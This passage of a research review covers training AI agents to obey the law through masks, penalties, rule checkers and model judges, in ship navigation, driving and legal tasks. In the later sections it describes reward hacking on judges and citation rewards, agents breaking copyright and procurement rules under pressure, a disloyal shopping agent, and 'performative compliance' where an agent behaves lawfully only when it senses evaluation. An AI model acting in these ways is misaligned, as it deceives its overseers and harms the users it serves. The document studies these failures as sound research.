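The number of violations per episode includes violations counted in two different ways. A ship that turns when it should stand on gets one violation for every 10-second step, but a ship that fails to give way gets only one for the whole encounter. A stand-on ship that turns away for 100 seconds can therefore get ten violations, while a ship that cuts across another's bow gets one.

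Each episode contains only one other ship, so averages above 2 probably consist largely of stand-on steps. Some of these steps may not breach the law, because the COLREGs let a stand-on vessel manoeuvre when the other ship fails to act, and in this experiment the other ship never acts. The formula for the stand-on vessel leaves out this permission and forbids significant turns until the program detects an emergency. An agent that prudently turned away earlier would get a violation for every step.

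The averages are therefore weak evidence about right of way. An agent could learn to give way in every crossing that required it and still barely improve its score, if it kept turning away when it should have kept its course and speed. A separate rate for each duty, based only on the encounters in which that duty arose, would be much more useful.

### Adding the mask after training

Adding the mask only after training cut the penalty agent's success rate on the constructed encounters from 90.7 to 47.6 per cent. The rate for the agent with no rule term fell by a similar amount.

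Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is that the policy has to reach a small goal from positions it rarely or never visited in training. The mask forces large turns, and the emergency controller can take the ship even further from the route the policy would have chosen. The emergency controller also had to steer more often with these agents, in about 10 per cent of steps, compared with 6 per cent for the agent trained with the mask. That agent had practised the forced turns and had lost points for each emergency step, so its training discouraged positions that lead to emergencies.

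### Results on recorded traffic

Krasowski and Althoff also searched one month of ship-tracking data from three areas off the US coast and found 49 critical encounters. In each, they replaced one ship with a trained agent.

| Agent | Goal reached | Collisions | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule term | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Penalty | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Masked | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |
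| No rule term, mask added after training | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Penalty, mask added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |

Here the penalty agent had slightly more violations than the agent with no rule term. Krasowski and Althoff do not explain the difference or test whether it is statistically significant. The difference amounts to three or four counted violations per agent over 49 encounters, and a single stand-on ship that turns for half a minute would account for three of them. It may be due to chance, but the design of the penalty could also have contributed, because the agent can reduce the penalty by moving away from an approaching ship even when its duty is to hold its course.

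The collision rates are just as uncertain. A rate of 0.41 per cent is two collisions in 490 runs, which is hardly different from the masked agents' zero.

Adding the mask after training did much less harm in the recorded encounters. The penalty agent's success rate fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the differences in success between the three masked versions were not statistically significant. These encounters were less dangerous, so the emergency controller rarely stepped in. Training with the mask seems to matter most where the mask will often intervene. Engineers who add the mask after training could miss the problem if they test only on ordinary traffic.

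### Whether the test was fair to penalties

The penalty in this experiment did not measure violations. Krasowski and Althoff took it from Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with its parameter values. For a ship approaching from starboard, it is

penalty = 75 / (1 + e^|φ|) × e^((0.004v − 0.007)d),

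where φ is the angle between the trained ship's heading and the other ship, v is the speed at which the other ship is approaching, and d is its distance. The formula has other values for ships to port and astern. Nothing in it checks whether the trained ship turned 20 degrees, acted in time or held its course.

Meyer and colleagues designed the penalty for a model ship 1.255 metres long. Because it was much smaller than the traffic around it, they required it to give way in every encounter. They therefore didn't need a term that rewarded standing on, as they would for a container ship.

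The parameter values are also a poor fit for faster ships. If distance is in metres and speed in metres per second, the penalty for a ship just off the starboard bow, approaching at 1 m/s, falls from about 28 at 100 metres to about 2 at 1,000 metres. Above 1.75 m/s, the exponent becomes positive, so the penalty grows with distance. At 3 m/s, it would be about 62 at 100 metres and more than 5,000 at 1,000 metres. The ships in the 2024 experiment started at 3 to 7 m/s. Krasowski and Althoff write that they kept the original values and mention no rescaling. If they did not rescale, the penalty would have been a bad guide to when a container ship should act.

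A penalty for risk also gives the ship no reason to make its intentions clear. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) is a study by members of the same Norwegian group. They defend using risk as a stand-in for the rules because the rules exist to reduce it. But they also point out that the sharp turns ships make to signal their intentions are often not the best choice for saving energy or even for reducing the risk of collision.

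The penalty agent also had less information than the mask. Its inputs included the other ship's distance, direction and rate of approach, but not its heading, and its network had no memory. As a result, it could not always tell a crossing from an overtaking, so even a perfect penalty would have been hard to learn from. The mask used the other ship's exact state and the history stored in the statechart.

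Later work removed several of these weaknesses. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, calculated the penalty directly from the give-way formulas. They also gave the policy a memory and the other ship's relative heading. Each verdict on compliance still came only after the manoeuvre's deadline. Before they added training on counterexamples found by search, their agent complied in 78.3 per cent of the test encounters in which a give-way rule applied, so it failed in roughly one in five despite the carefully built penalty. Including encounters where no rule applied would raise the compliance rate to 95.7 per cent. They trained no agent without the penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty contributed to compliance. The 78.3 per cent figure is also not comparable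 with violations per episode.

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in crowded coastal waters. Their mask removes only headings that would lead to a collision within the next few control steps, and contains no right-of-way rule. The agent with this mask succeeded in 93 per cent of runs along a coast and 90 per cent at a harbour entrance, compared with 83 and 77 per cent for an agent rewarded for following the COLREGs. These percentages are consistent with about 30 runs per agent and setting, which would mean 28 successes against 25 along the coast and 27 against 23 at the harbour entrance. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. *Sim2Sea* does not report how often either agent obeyed the COLREGs.

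The 2024 experiment is therefore a fair test of one penalty, which Krasowski and Althoff chose to represent common practice in ship research, but not of penalties in general. A better penalty would probably have narrowed the gap in violations, though it could not have offered the same guarantee as blocking them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Krasowski and Althoff prove that a ship restricted to the permitted actions satisfies their formulas. The proof covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea, with no traffic separation zones or fixed obstacles, and assumes that no encounter rule applies at the start. It also assumes that the trained ship measures the other's position, course and speed without error. A radar error could put the statechart in the wrong state, and the mask would then enforce the wrong rule.

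The proof also depends on the ship moving as the program predicts. The model leaves out wind and current, and it lets the agent set the turning rate directly, as if a loaded container ship could start and stop turning at once. Cui and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their policy on a real 17-ton vessel, with fixed obstacles and a coastline that existed only in its computer. A version without the network component that processes earlier observations steered erratically and collided. According to Cui's team, the mask gave only partial protection because it was based on a much simpler model of motion than the vessel's actual behaviour.

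The search also has to find a compliant manoeuvre whenever the ship must give way. The hand-tuned parameters are meant to ensure this, but Krasowski and Althoff have not proved that they always do. A mask needs a fallback for when no permitted action remains. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system for cars that filters out unsafe lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control when no lane changes remain. Following the car ahead is a reasonable fallback on a motorway, but a ship has no equally simple option.

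Finally, the guarantee applies to the formulas, which can differ from the law. Under the COLREGs, an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past, but the statechart leaves the overtaking state as soon as the ships are no longer on a collision course. Suppose a fast ship turns away from a slower one, draws level on its starboard side and then turns back towards it. If the ships are still far enough apart not to trigger an emergency, the definitions can classify the fast ship as the stand-on vessel. The mask would then make it hold its course towards a ship it is legally required to avoid, and the checker would record no violation.

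## Demonstrations, rule checkers and model judges as sources of the training signal

The masks and penalties in the ship experiments came from rules or formulas that engineers had written down. A training signal can also come from recordings of people, who follow many rules that nobody has formalised, or from a language model that grades the agent's actions against the text of the law.

### Learning from human drivers

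*SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from signalised intersections in several Chinese cities, illustrates the bad habits an agent could learn by imitation. In Tianjin, the rate of red-light running among non-motorised road users was 41.71 per cent. In Xi'an, the researchers' program flagged 4.28 per cent of motor vehicles as possibly driving the wrong way.

A policy that copied Tianjin's cyclists perfectly would run about four red lights in ten. More recordings wouldn't help, because they would only bring the policy closer to the human rate. Some policies trained by imitation also do things that no person did. If six drivers in ten brake at 3 m/s² for a car from the right and the other four don't brake, a policy that outputs a single number and learns by minimising squared error will learn the average, 1.8 m/s², which matches none of the drivers and may be too little to give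 way.

Driving habits also reflect what the police enforce. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) describes a program that compared recorded Chinese traffic with digitised traffic law. In about 20 minutes of recordings from one intersection, every traffic-light violation was a driver running a yellow light. China punishes drivers severely for running a red light and more leniently for running a yellow one. An agent trained on these recordings would learn the law as drivers expect the police to enforce it.

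Some researchers see drivers' rule violations as useful information. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that road users broke a safe-distance rule more often, and by a larger margin, than the speed limit. It suggests that such measurements reveal how important a rule is, and that engineers could use them to shape rewards so that agents drive more like people. But a rule that many drivers break can still matter, since following too closely is dangerous however common it is. The recordings also don't show whether people ignore a rule because it is pointless or because nobody enforces it.

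Engineers can filter legal violations out of the demonstrations, but the filter needs a rule checker, so they still have to formalise the rule. Kurenkov, Marvi and Schmidt (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four large driving datasets and concluded that some need robust filtering because of noise and undesirable driving.

Demonstrations also influence rule checkers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) used recorded traffic to make its predicates more concrete, so human habits had already helped shape the test it applied to human drivers.

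Recordings of human behavior are most useful for teaching what the law leaves open, such as how early to slow down and how large a gap to leave. They are a poor source for learning legal duties that people routinely ignore.

### A driving model refined with the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues at the University of Surrey and George Washington University trained a vision-language-action model using both demonstrations and a rule checker. This type of neural network takes a camera image and text and outputs driving commands. Their model produces a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a written explanation.

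In the first stage, the model learned to imitate an expert using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. The expert was a program that followed a planned route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. The model proposes four actions for the same image.
2. A simple motion model predicts where each action would take the car over a short period.
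3. A second vision-language model, which does not itself learn, lists facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross.
4. A logic program uses these facts to decide which rules apply and whether each action satisfies them.
5. Training makes the actions that score above the group's average more likely.

The checker reduces selected provisions of the UK Highway Code to three tests. The speed test uses the lowest of four limits, based on road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The following-distance test multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, so rain or poor visibility increases the required gap. The priority test identifies people the car must give way to, such as a pedestrian at a zebra crossing or one waiting to cross a road the car is turning into. The car passes this test if the proposed action starts to slow it down.

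A satisfied rule scores +1 and a violated rule −1. Rules that don't apply are left out, so the car earns nothing for yielding on an empty road. The reward is

reward = (S + 0.05k) / n − d²,

where n is the number of active rules, S is the sum of their scores, k is the number satisfied, and d is the distance between the proposed action and the expert's.

Dagda and colleagues compared three versions of the second stage on about 3,600 held-out images. The best version improved on imitation alone as follows:

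| Measure | Imitation only | Imitation, then rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores run from −1 (always violated when active) to +1 (always satisfied). After imitation alone, the model failed every priority test, but its overall pass rate was 92.9 per cent, so priority tests can have made up no more than about 7 per cent of the total. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the car was fairly law-abiding, even though it never slowed for pedestrians.

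### The price of one violation

Because the reward averages over the active rules, each violation lowers it less when more rules apply. If priority is the only active rule, yielding earns 1.05 and failing to yield earns −1, a difference of 2.05. If all three rules are active and the car satisfies the other two, yielding still earns 1.05, but failing to yield earns (1 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.37, a difference of about 0.68. The penalty for failing to yield is therefore a third as large when the car must also watch its speed and its distance to the car ahead, although the pedestrian is no safer.

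This matters because the penalty for departing from the expert doesn't shrink. Suppose the expert drives on at full throttle and yielding would require no throttle at all. The departure costs 1² = 1:

| Active rules | Gain from yielding | Cost of departing from the expert | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1 | Yield |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1 | Yield, barely |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1 | Drive on |

With three active rules, copying the expert's mistake earns more reward than correcting it whenever the correction would require a throttle change of more than about 0.83. Summing the scores instead of averaging them would keep the penalty for a violation at 2.05 in every scene.

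The effect also depends on how the training method compares the four actions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each action's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. A variant called GDPO does this separately for the rules and for the imitation penalty, so the shrinking penalty for a violation largely cancels out if the four actions differ on only one rule. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average without dividing, so the penalty still shrinks. Dr. GRPO nevertheless produced the best results and had no priority violations in the test, so the smaller penalty did no visible harm there. It could still matter with an expert that breaks the rules more blatantly or a checker with twenty rules instead of three.

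### How much the Highway Code result proves

Each test image came from one of the expert's drives, and the model only predicted the next five steps. Its predictions never controlled the car, so predicting the brake too late didn't bring the car closer to a pedestrian in the next image. Dagda and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies entirely on pre-collected simulator data and list driving in the simulator as future work.

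The same kind of checker supplied both the reward and the test results. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority rule stays inactive, and the car can drive on without a recorded violation in training or in the test. The result of zero violations therefore covers only the pedestrians the model detected. CARLA records the true state of each scene, so a test based on those records would have been more independent.

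The priority test is also lenient, because it only checks whether the car has begun to slow. A car that slows and then crosses in front of the pedestrian could pass the test. Slowing down helps with all three rules, and the reward contains no term for reaching the destination. The version trained with Dr. GRPO braked in 38.7 per cent of straight-driving cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two, and accelerated in only 4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent. Dagda and colleagues see this as a sign of compliance, but it could equally be the start of the stalling that badly balanced rewards produce.

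The comparison with imitation is also weaker than it looks. After the first stage, the average throttle error was 47 per cent. Throttle ranges from 0 to 1, so a model that always chose half throttle would be off by at most 50 per cent. The imitator had apparently learned little about when to accelerate, so its failure to yield is weak evidence of what a good imitator could learn. The second stage added 15 more passes through the data, with the expert's actions included in the reward, and cut the throttle error to 19 per cent. A control with the same extra training but no rule feedback would have shown how much of the improvement came from the Highway Code.

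When Dagda and colleagues removed one rule at a time from the reward, the rate of priority violations rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent without the priority rule. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. But the rate also rose to 5.4 per cent without the speed rule and to 4.4 per cent without the distance rule, even though the priority rule was still in the reward.

The imitator complied with the speed rule in only 43.6 per cent of images with icy roads, which the team attribute to demonstrations that broke the rules. However, they describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model may have mistaken wet tarmac for ice.

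The experiment provides good evidence for one modest claim, that training with a checker can teach an agent a response it failed to learn from earlier training on demonstrations, at least as the checker measures it.

### When no predicate captures the duty

Some legal duties are hard to reduce to tests of speed and distance. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A program that checks only the price limit would not flag this purchase, but a human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

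Having the program require the lowest price wouldn't fix this, because whether paying more is disloyal depends on the agent's reason for doing so. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100, and chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable. That choice is probably reasonable.

A language model can read a description of the circumstances and give a verdict. Engineers give this model, the judge, the legal text and a record of what the agent did. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a fixed word, such as "permitted" or "prohibited", which a program converts into a number. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) uses a judge in this way for a task outside law, in which a model reads documents that contain both useful and harmful instructions. The judge decides, for each instruction,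 whether the model followed it. The reward is

(useful instructions followed) − λ × (harmful instructions followed) + a small term for correct format,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The same design would work for legal duties, with one verdict for each duty. Separate verdicts tell the learner which duty it broke, whereas a single grade for the whole episode does not.

Engineers can also limit the model judge to questions that need judgement. In *ContextLens* (2026), a language model answers specific questions about a case, and fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict under the European Union's data-protection law (the GDPR) or its AI Act. For the AI Act, the rules form a graph in which each answer leads to the next question and each end point quotes the relevant articles. If the verdict is wrong, a lawyer can find the answer that caused it. *LegalOne* (2026), which trains models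 on legal reasoning, uses a model judge with reference answers to grade predictions of court judgments. It uses simpler measures for other tasks, such as word overlap for reciting statutes.

### Teaching language models to recognise violations

Two studies from 2025 trained language models to judge cases under data-protection and AI law. Neither trained an agent to act lawfully.

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to decide whether a case was permitted, prohibited or outside the law's scope. It used 6,348 cases under the GDPR, the AI Act and HIPAA (the US medical privacy law). The model first learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

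An overlapping team (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Compliance*) had another large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, invent one permitted and one prohibited case for each provision of the AI Act and the GDPR. A smaller model again learned to imitate the larger one before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a correct verdict in the required format earned a reward of about 1.11, a wrong verdict in that format earned 0.11, and any answer in the wrong format earned 0.

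| Cases | Starting model | After imitating a larger model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context Reasoner*, average of three laws | 70.65% | 87.36% | 88.29% |
| *Safety Compliance*, AI Act | 56.41% | 63.66% | 66.86% |
| *Safety Compliance*, GDPR | 65.42% | 75.69% | 77.27% |

Most of the improvement in both studies came before reinforcement learning. In *Context Reasoner*, about 9 of the 17.6 points came from an earlier round of imitation on science and mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning added 0.93 points. The average gives each law equal weight, although only about 43 of the roughly 1,270 test cases fall under HIPAA. Judging by the size of the test sets, the 0.93 points amount to one more correct HIPAA case, three more GDPR cases and none under the AI Act.

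A correct verdict also doesn't mean that the model understood the case. Hu, Li and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about who had sent what information to whom, and about whom. The fully trained model answered 75.33 per cent correctly, which was lower than its accuracy on verdicts. About 78 per cent of the GDPR cases were prohibited, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would have done well on those cases without reading them. The reward checked only the verdict, so it couldn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

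The invented cases are split evenly between permitted and prohibited, so guessing gives 50 per cent, but it isn't clear that their labels are right. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, yet it scored only 59.03 per cent on those about the AI Act and 64.03 per cent on those about the GDPR. Three doctoral students rated a sample highly for coherence, relevance and fit with the regulation, but that is different from deciding each case independently and comparing the verdicts. The smaller model may have surpassed its teacher by learning more about the law, or by learning how DeepSeek phrases a case that is supposed to be illegal. Testing it on cases decided by courts would help to show which explanation is right.

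### When the judge is wrong

A model judge that is right two times out of three can still train an agent if its mistakes are random. Suppose a lawful action earns a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.67 and an unlawful one with a probability of 0.33. Over many attempts, the lawful action earns about twice as much. But a model's mistakes are rarely random. If the judge always accepts one kind of unlawful action, for instance because the agent describes it as "necessary for the service", that action earns 1 every time and the agent learns to use that phrase.

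*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows a similar failure with a reward for citing genuine statutes. During training, that reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score for applying the law correctly barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The reward measured the share of citations that were genuine, so the model could raise it by adding real citations without removing invented ones. For example, an answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, and adding eight more real ones raises the score to 0.9.

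*Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that judged rewards are noisy, costly and easy to game. It proposes writing the law in a formal language so that a proof checker can replace the judge and provide, in the paper's words, "a perfect reward signal". The signal would be perfect only relative to the formal text, and a proof checker does not make the duty of loyalty any easier to formalise.

Model judges are better suited to duties that depend on reasons and circumstances, and rule checkers to anything that can be measured. If engineers must use a model judge, they should have lawyers grade a sample of the trained agent's actions as well as a fixed set of cases, because training pushes the agent towards actions the model judge wrongly approves.

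### Knowing the law and obeying it

A model that can identify a violation may still commit it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on commercial tasks and found that they often put completing the task ahead of complying with copyright law. Violations rose sharply when users pressured the agents.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions included an environmental regulation for large purchases, and suppliers certified under it charged nearly twice as much as the others. Including the regulation did not ensure compliance. Stating the penalty could even reduce compliance, because it turned the duty into a calculation that favoured the cheaper, unlawful supplier. Developers' descriptions of how they trained their models didn't predict which models would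 comply.

To train for lawful conduct, engineers therefore need to reward what the agent does. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) offers a possible format. It gives agents ordinary, harmless requests in 600 categories across six areas of EU law and checks their software commands against written legal criteria. A program can do the checking, so the same criteria could supply a reward. Engineers who train on these criteria then need a different test to find out whether the agent has learned the law or only the criteria.

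### Law-following AI and legal alignment

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that obedience to the law should be a general design requirement for AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and that these agents should refuse to break the law even if their users tell them to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that an agent will follow the law before they entrust it with public power.

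The proposal faces a legal obstacle. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so it makes little sense to say that they should follow the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) explains this problem and proposes changing the law to impose duties on agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this feasible and points to existing parallels, such as English admiralty procedure, in which a claimant can sue the ship itself.

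Developers can train agents without waiting for such a reform. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that engineers could design agents to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing. A model judge can already apply this standard, although it is harder to apply to offences that depend on intent.

Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" for a broader programme that includes training agents to comply with legal rules and borrowing both the methods judges use to interpret vague texts and legal concepts such as the duty of loyalty. They argue that legislation has a legitimacy that AI companies' behavioural guidelines lack, because it comes from a public process that people can influence and contest. Courts have also spent a long time working out what legal rules mean in particular cases. Kolt and colleagues present the law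 as a minimum standard, since an agent can behave badly without breaking it.

The argument from legitimacy is strong for the text of the law, but engineers still make many of the choices that determine the reward. They decide whether the agent follows the law of the place where it runs, where its developer is based, or where the people it affects live. They also choose which areas of law to include and whether the model judge should follow the wording or the purpose of a rule. A company that makes these choices in private keeps some of the power that legal alignment was supposed to give the public.

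*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the idea, covered only a defined set of rules, because following all laws seemed both hard and unnecessary. One objection in the discussion is that an agent trained on human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. The copyright results count against this, because wanting a job finished is also a human preference, and the agents often gave in when users pressed them.

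### Disputed law and outward compliance

Training cases usually come with one correct answer, but lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. If courts are split on a question and the training data include only one side, the agent learns to be confident where a good lawyer would be cautious. Kolt and colleagues note that human agents sometimes have a duty to ask their principal for clarification, and engineers could reward an AI agent for asking too. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a lawful action, −2 for an unlawful one, and 0.5 for asking. Acting then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the agent puts the probability that the action is lawful above (0.5 + 2)/(1 + 2), or about 83 per cent. If the reward for asking is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 97 per cent, and the agent will ask about nearly everything.

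Hernandez Delgado raises a deeper problem with training an agent on either the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent trained on the letter may look for the nearest action that the wording doesn't forbid, even if it defeats the rule's purpose. Training it on the spirit requires judgements about what the rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. This is a fair criticism of the claim that law is an easier target than human values, but law is still a useful target, because a statute and a line of court decisions rule out many readings that an instruction to "be fair" would allow.

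Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears to follow the law during evaluation but behaves differently once oversight weakens. Reward alone can't prevent this. If a policy obeys the law only when it detects a test, and it recognises every training episode as a test, it will behave the same in training as a policy that always obeys, and the two will receive the same rewards. The training signal therefore won't favour the policy that always obeys. According to Hernandez Delgado, even the proponents of law-following AI accept that current methods can't reliably produce agents that follow the law.

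This objection applies to every training signal, so it is a reason not to rely on training alone, rather than a reason to prefer company guidelines or human preferences over law. Where a program can recognise a forbidden action in advance, engineers can block it, as the mask did for the ships, so the agent can't take it whether or not it detects a test. Engineers can't block disloyalty in the same way, because a loyal agent would sometimes buy the $450 item too.

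## Exceptions, conflicting rules and situations the rule did not foresee

Penalties, masks and model judges work best when the law gives one clear answer. Four kinds of situation are harder:

- A lawful exception. A van has broken down in the car's lane, next to a solid line that drivers may not normally cross. German law lets the driver cross it to get past.
- A conflict of duties. One vessel is approaching a ship from starboard, so the ship must give way. Another is approaching from port, so the ship must hold its course and speed.
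- A gap. Four cars reach a junction without signs at the same moment, one from each side. Each has another car on its right, so all four must wait.
- A duty that arises only after a breach. A car has wrongly entered a junction ahead of a car with priority. It should now clear the junction instead of stopping in the middle.

### Passing a blocked lane

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars to pass an obstacle by crossing a solid line. They built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator and used 800 of them for training. In each scenario, an object blocks the car's lane on an 80-metre route, and the car has to leave the lane, pass the object and return.

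The agent receives a small overhead image of the road, the car, the obstacle and the planned route. In the simpler design, it chooses an acceleration and a turning rate at every step. In the other, it chooses only how far to the side the car should move, then a program calculates a smooth path and a controller steers the car along it.

The car earns 60 points for finishing in its own lane and 10 for finishing outside it. The reward also includes a rulebook with three rules. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, and staying in the lane and staying on the road rank equally below that. The penalties for leaving the lane or the road grow with the distance driven outside it. Near an obstacle, the program cuts both to a tenth and leaves the collision penalty unchanged. If the penalty for leaving the lane is normally 1 point per metre, a car that drives 30 metres outside its lane loses 30 points on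 a clear road and 3 points near an obstacle.

Training began with 3,000 steps of ordinary town driving and continued with blocked lanes, up to 40,000 steps. Bogdoll and colleagues tried two learning methods, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings, and Rainbow, which does not. They tested the path design only with DreamerV3:

| Design | Penalties near an obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
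| Direct control | Unchanged | The scenarios were too hard for both methods |
| Direct control | Cut to a tenth | No clear effect |
| Planned path | Unchanged | Much better progress and more successful finishes |
| Planned path | Cut to a tenth | Better still, but below 100 per cent success |

The exception helped only after the agent could produce sensible paths, and the agent may not have needed it to learn to pass. With a lane penalty of 1 point per metre, a car that takes the full 30-point penalty and then finishes correctly still gains 30 points. In that case, the lower penalty would have made passing more attractive but would not have been the only reason to pass.

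In most of the failures, the car returned to its lane too early. Bogdoll and colleagues do not explain why. The car still received a reduced penalty for every metre outside its lane, and the full penalty resumed where the area around the obstacle ended. Both could have encouraged an early return. Extending that area would be a simple way to test the second explanation.

The study did not test whether a car can recognise when the exception applies. The simulator lowered the penalties based on its own exact record of the scene, known as ground truth. The agent did have to find the obstacle in the picture, but every blocked-lane scenario contained an object that justified crossing the line. On a real road, the vehicle ahead may have broken down, or it may be queuing at a red light. A car that mistakes a waiting vehicle for a broken-down one will overtake the queue on the wrong side of the road.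 Testing for this mistake requires scenarios in which the lane looks blocked but the exception does not apply.

The reward was also broader than the legal exception, because it penalised leaving the road no more heavily than crossing the line. A blocked lane does not by itself entitle a driver to use the pavement. In the path design, the car's speed setting was fixed, so the agent could not choose to wait for oncoming traffic to pass. The scenario description mentions no oncoming traffic, which is the main danger when a driver crosses a solid line.

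### Exceptions and duties after a breach

A defeasible rule is one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Priority to the right at a junction can serve as an example, with three provisions:

1. Do not enter the junction ahead of a car coming from the right.
2. If a police officer waves you on, you may enter.
3. If you have entered wrongly, clear the junction without delay.

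In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) distinguishes failing to comply with a rule from violating it. A car that enters on the officer's signal does not comply with the first provision, but it does not violate it either, because the signal overrides the provision and it is no longer in force. A rule checker without this distinction would penalise the car for following the officer's signal.

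Alcaraz writes a rule with an exception as "(not q) → duty", where "not q" means that the agent cannot establish that the exception q applies. If the car's cameras miss an officer waving it through, the duty to wait remains. This default is sensible for right of way because missing an exception usually causes a delay, while wrongly detecting one can cause a crash.

The third provision is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because the agent has broken another one. It is easy to mistake for an exception. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain the difference with a well-known puzzle about holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

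A white fence away from the sea still breaks the first rule, although it is better than a fence of another colour. A fence by the sea doesn't break that rule, so it need not be white. Rewriting the junction rule as "you may enter if you clear the junction quickly" would be the same mistake as permitting white fences everywhere. It would make a breach lawful, and an agent trained on it could cut in whenever it was fast enough.

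Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system for reasoning about obligations, cannot represent the fence rules properly because it treats whatever follows from an obligatory state as obligatory too. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so a duty to have a white fence produces a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the rule against having one. Engineers therefore need a formalism that can represent a breach and derive the duties that arise from it.

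Agents also need a way to decide which of two conflicting rules is the exception. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses the order and scope of the instructions. If someone first forbids a broad class of actions and later permits or requires something within it, the later instruction becomes an exception. A strictly narrower prohibition becomes an exception to a permission or an obligation regardless of which came first. With this method, engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules by hand, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between two equally broad duties from the same text.

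### Why a flat penalty fails after a breach

A car breaks the right-of-way rule by driving into a junction in front of a car from the right, but once it has wrongly entered, it corrects the mistake by continuing forward. A penalty that depends only on the movement cannot discourage driving forward before the car enters and encourage it afterwards.

Suppose the car has entered and can either drive on, which takes two more steps, or stop for three steps until the other car has gone round it and then leave, which takes five. Ignoring discounting, the penalties are:

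| Penalty | Drive on | Stop, then leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 once, for entering wrongly | 10 | 10 |
| 5 for every forward step ahead of the car with priority, including entry | 15 | 5 |
| 10 for entering wrongly, then 4 for every step in the junction | 18 | 30 |

The single penalty does not affect what the car does after it has entered, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 would not change this. The penalty on forward steps is worse, because it teaches the car to stop in the middle of the junction. The last version depends on the car's history, which a reward machine can track. After the breach, the machine moves to a state called "wrongly entered", in which it penalizes the car for staying instead of for moving.

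The 10-point penalty for entering has to remain. Without it, the car would lose only 8 points for cutting in and clearing the junction in two steps, and the follow-up duty would in effect let it break the rule in exchange for that penalty. A separate penalty for making other drivers brake should also stay, so that the car does not race out of the junction.

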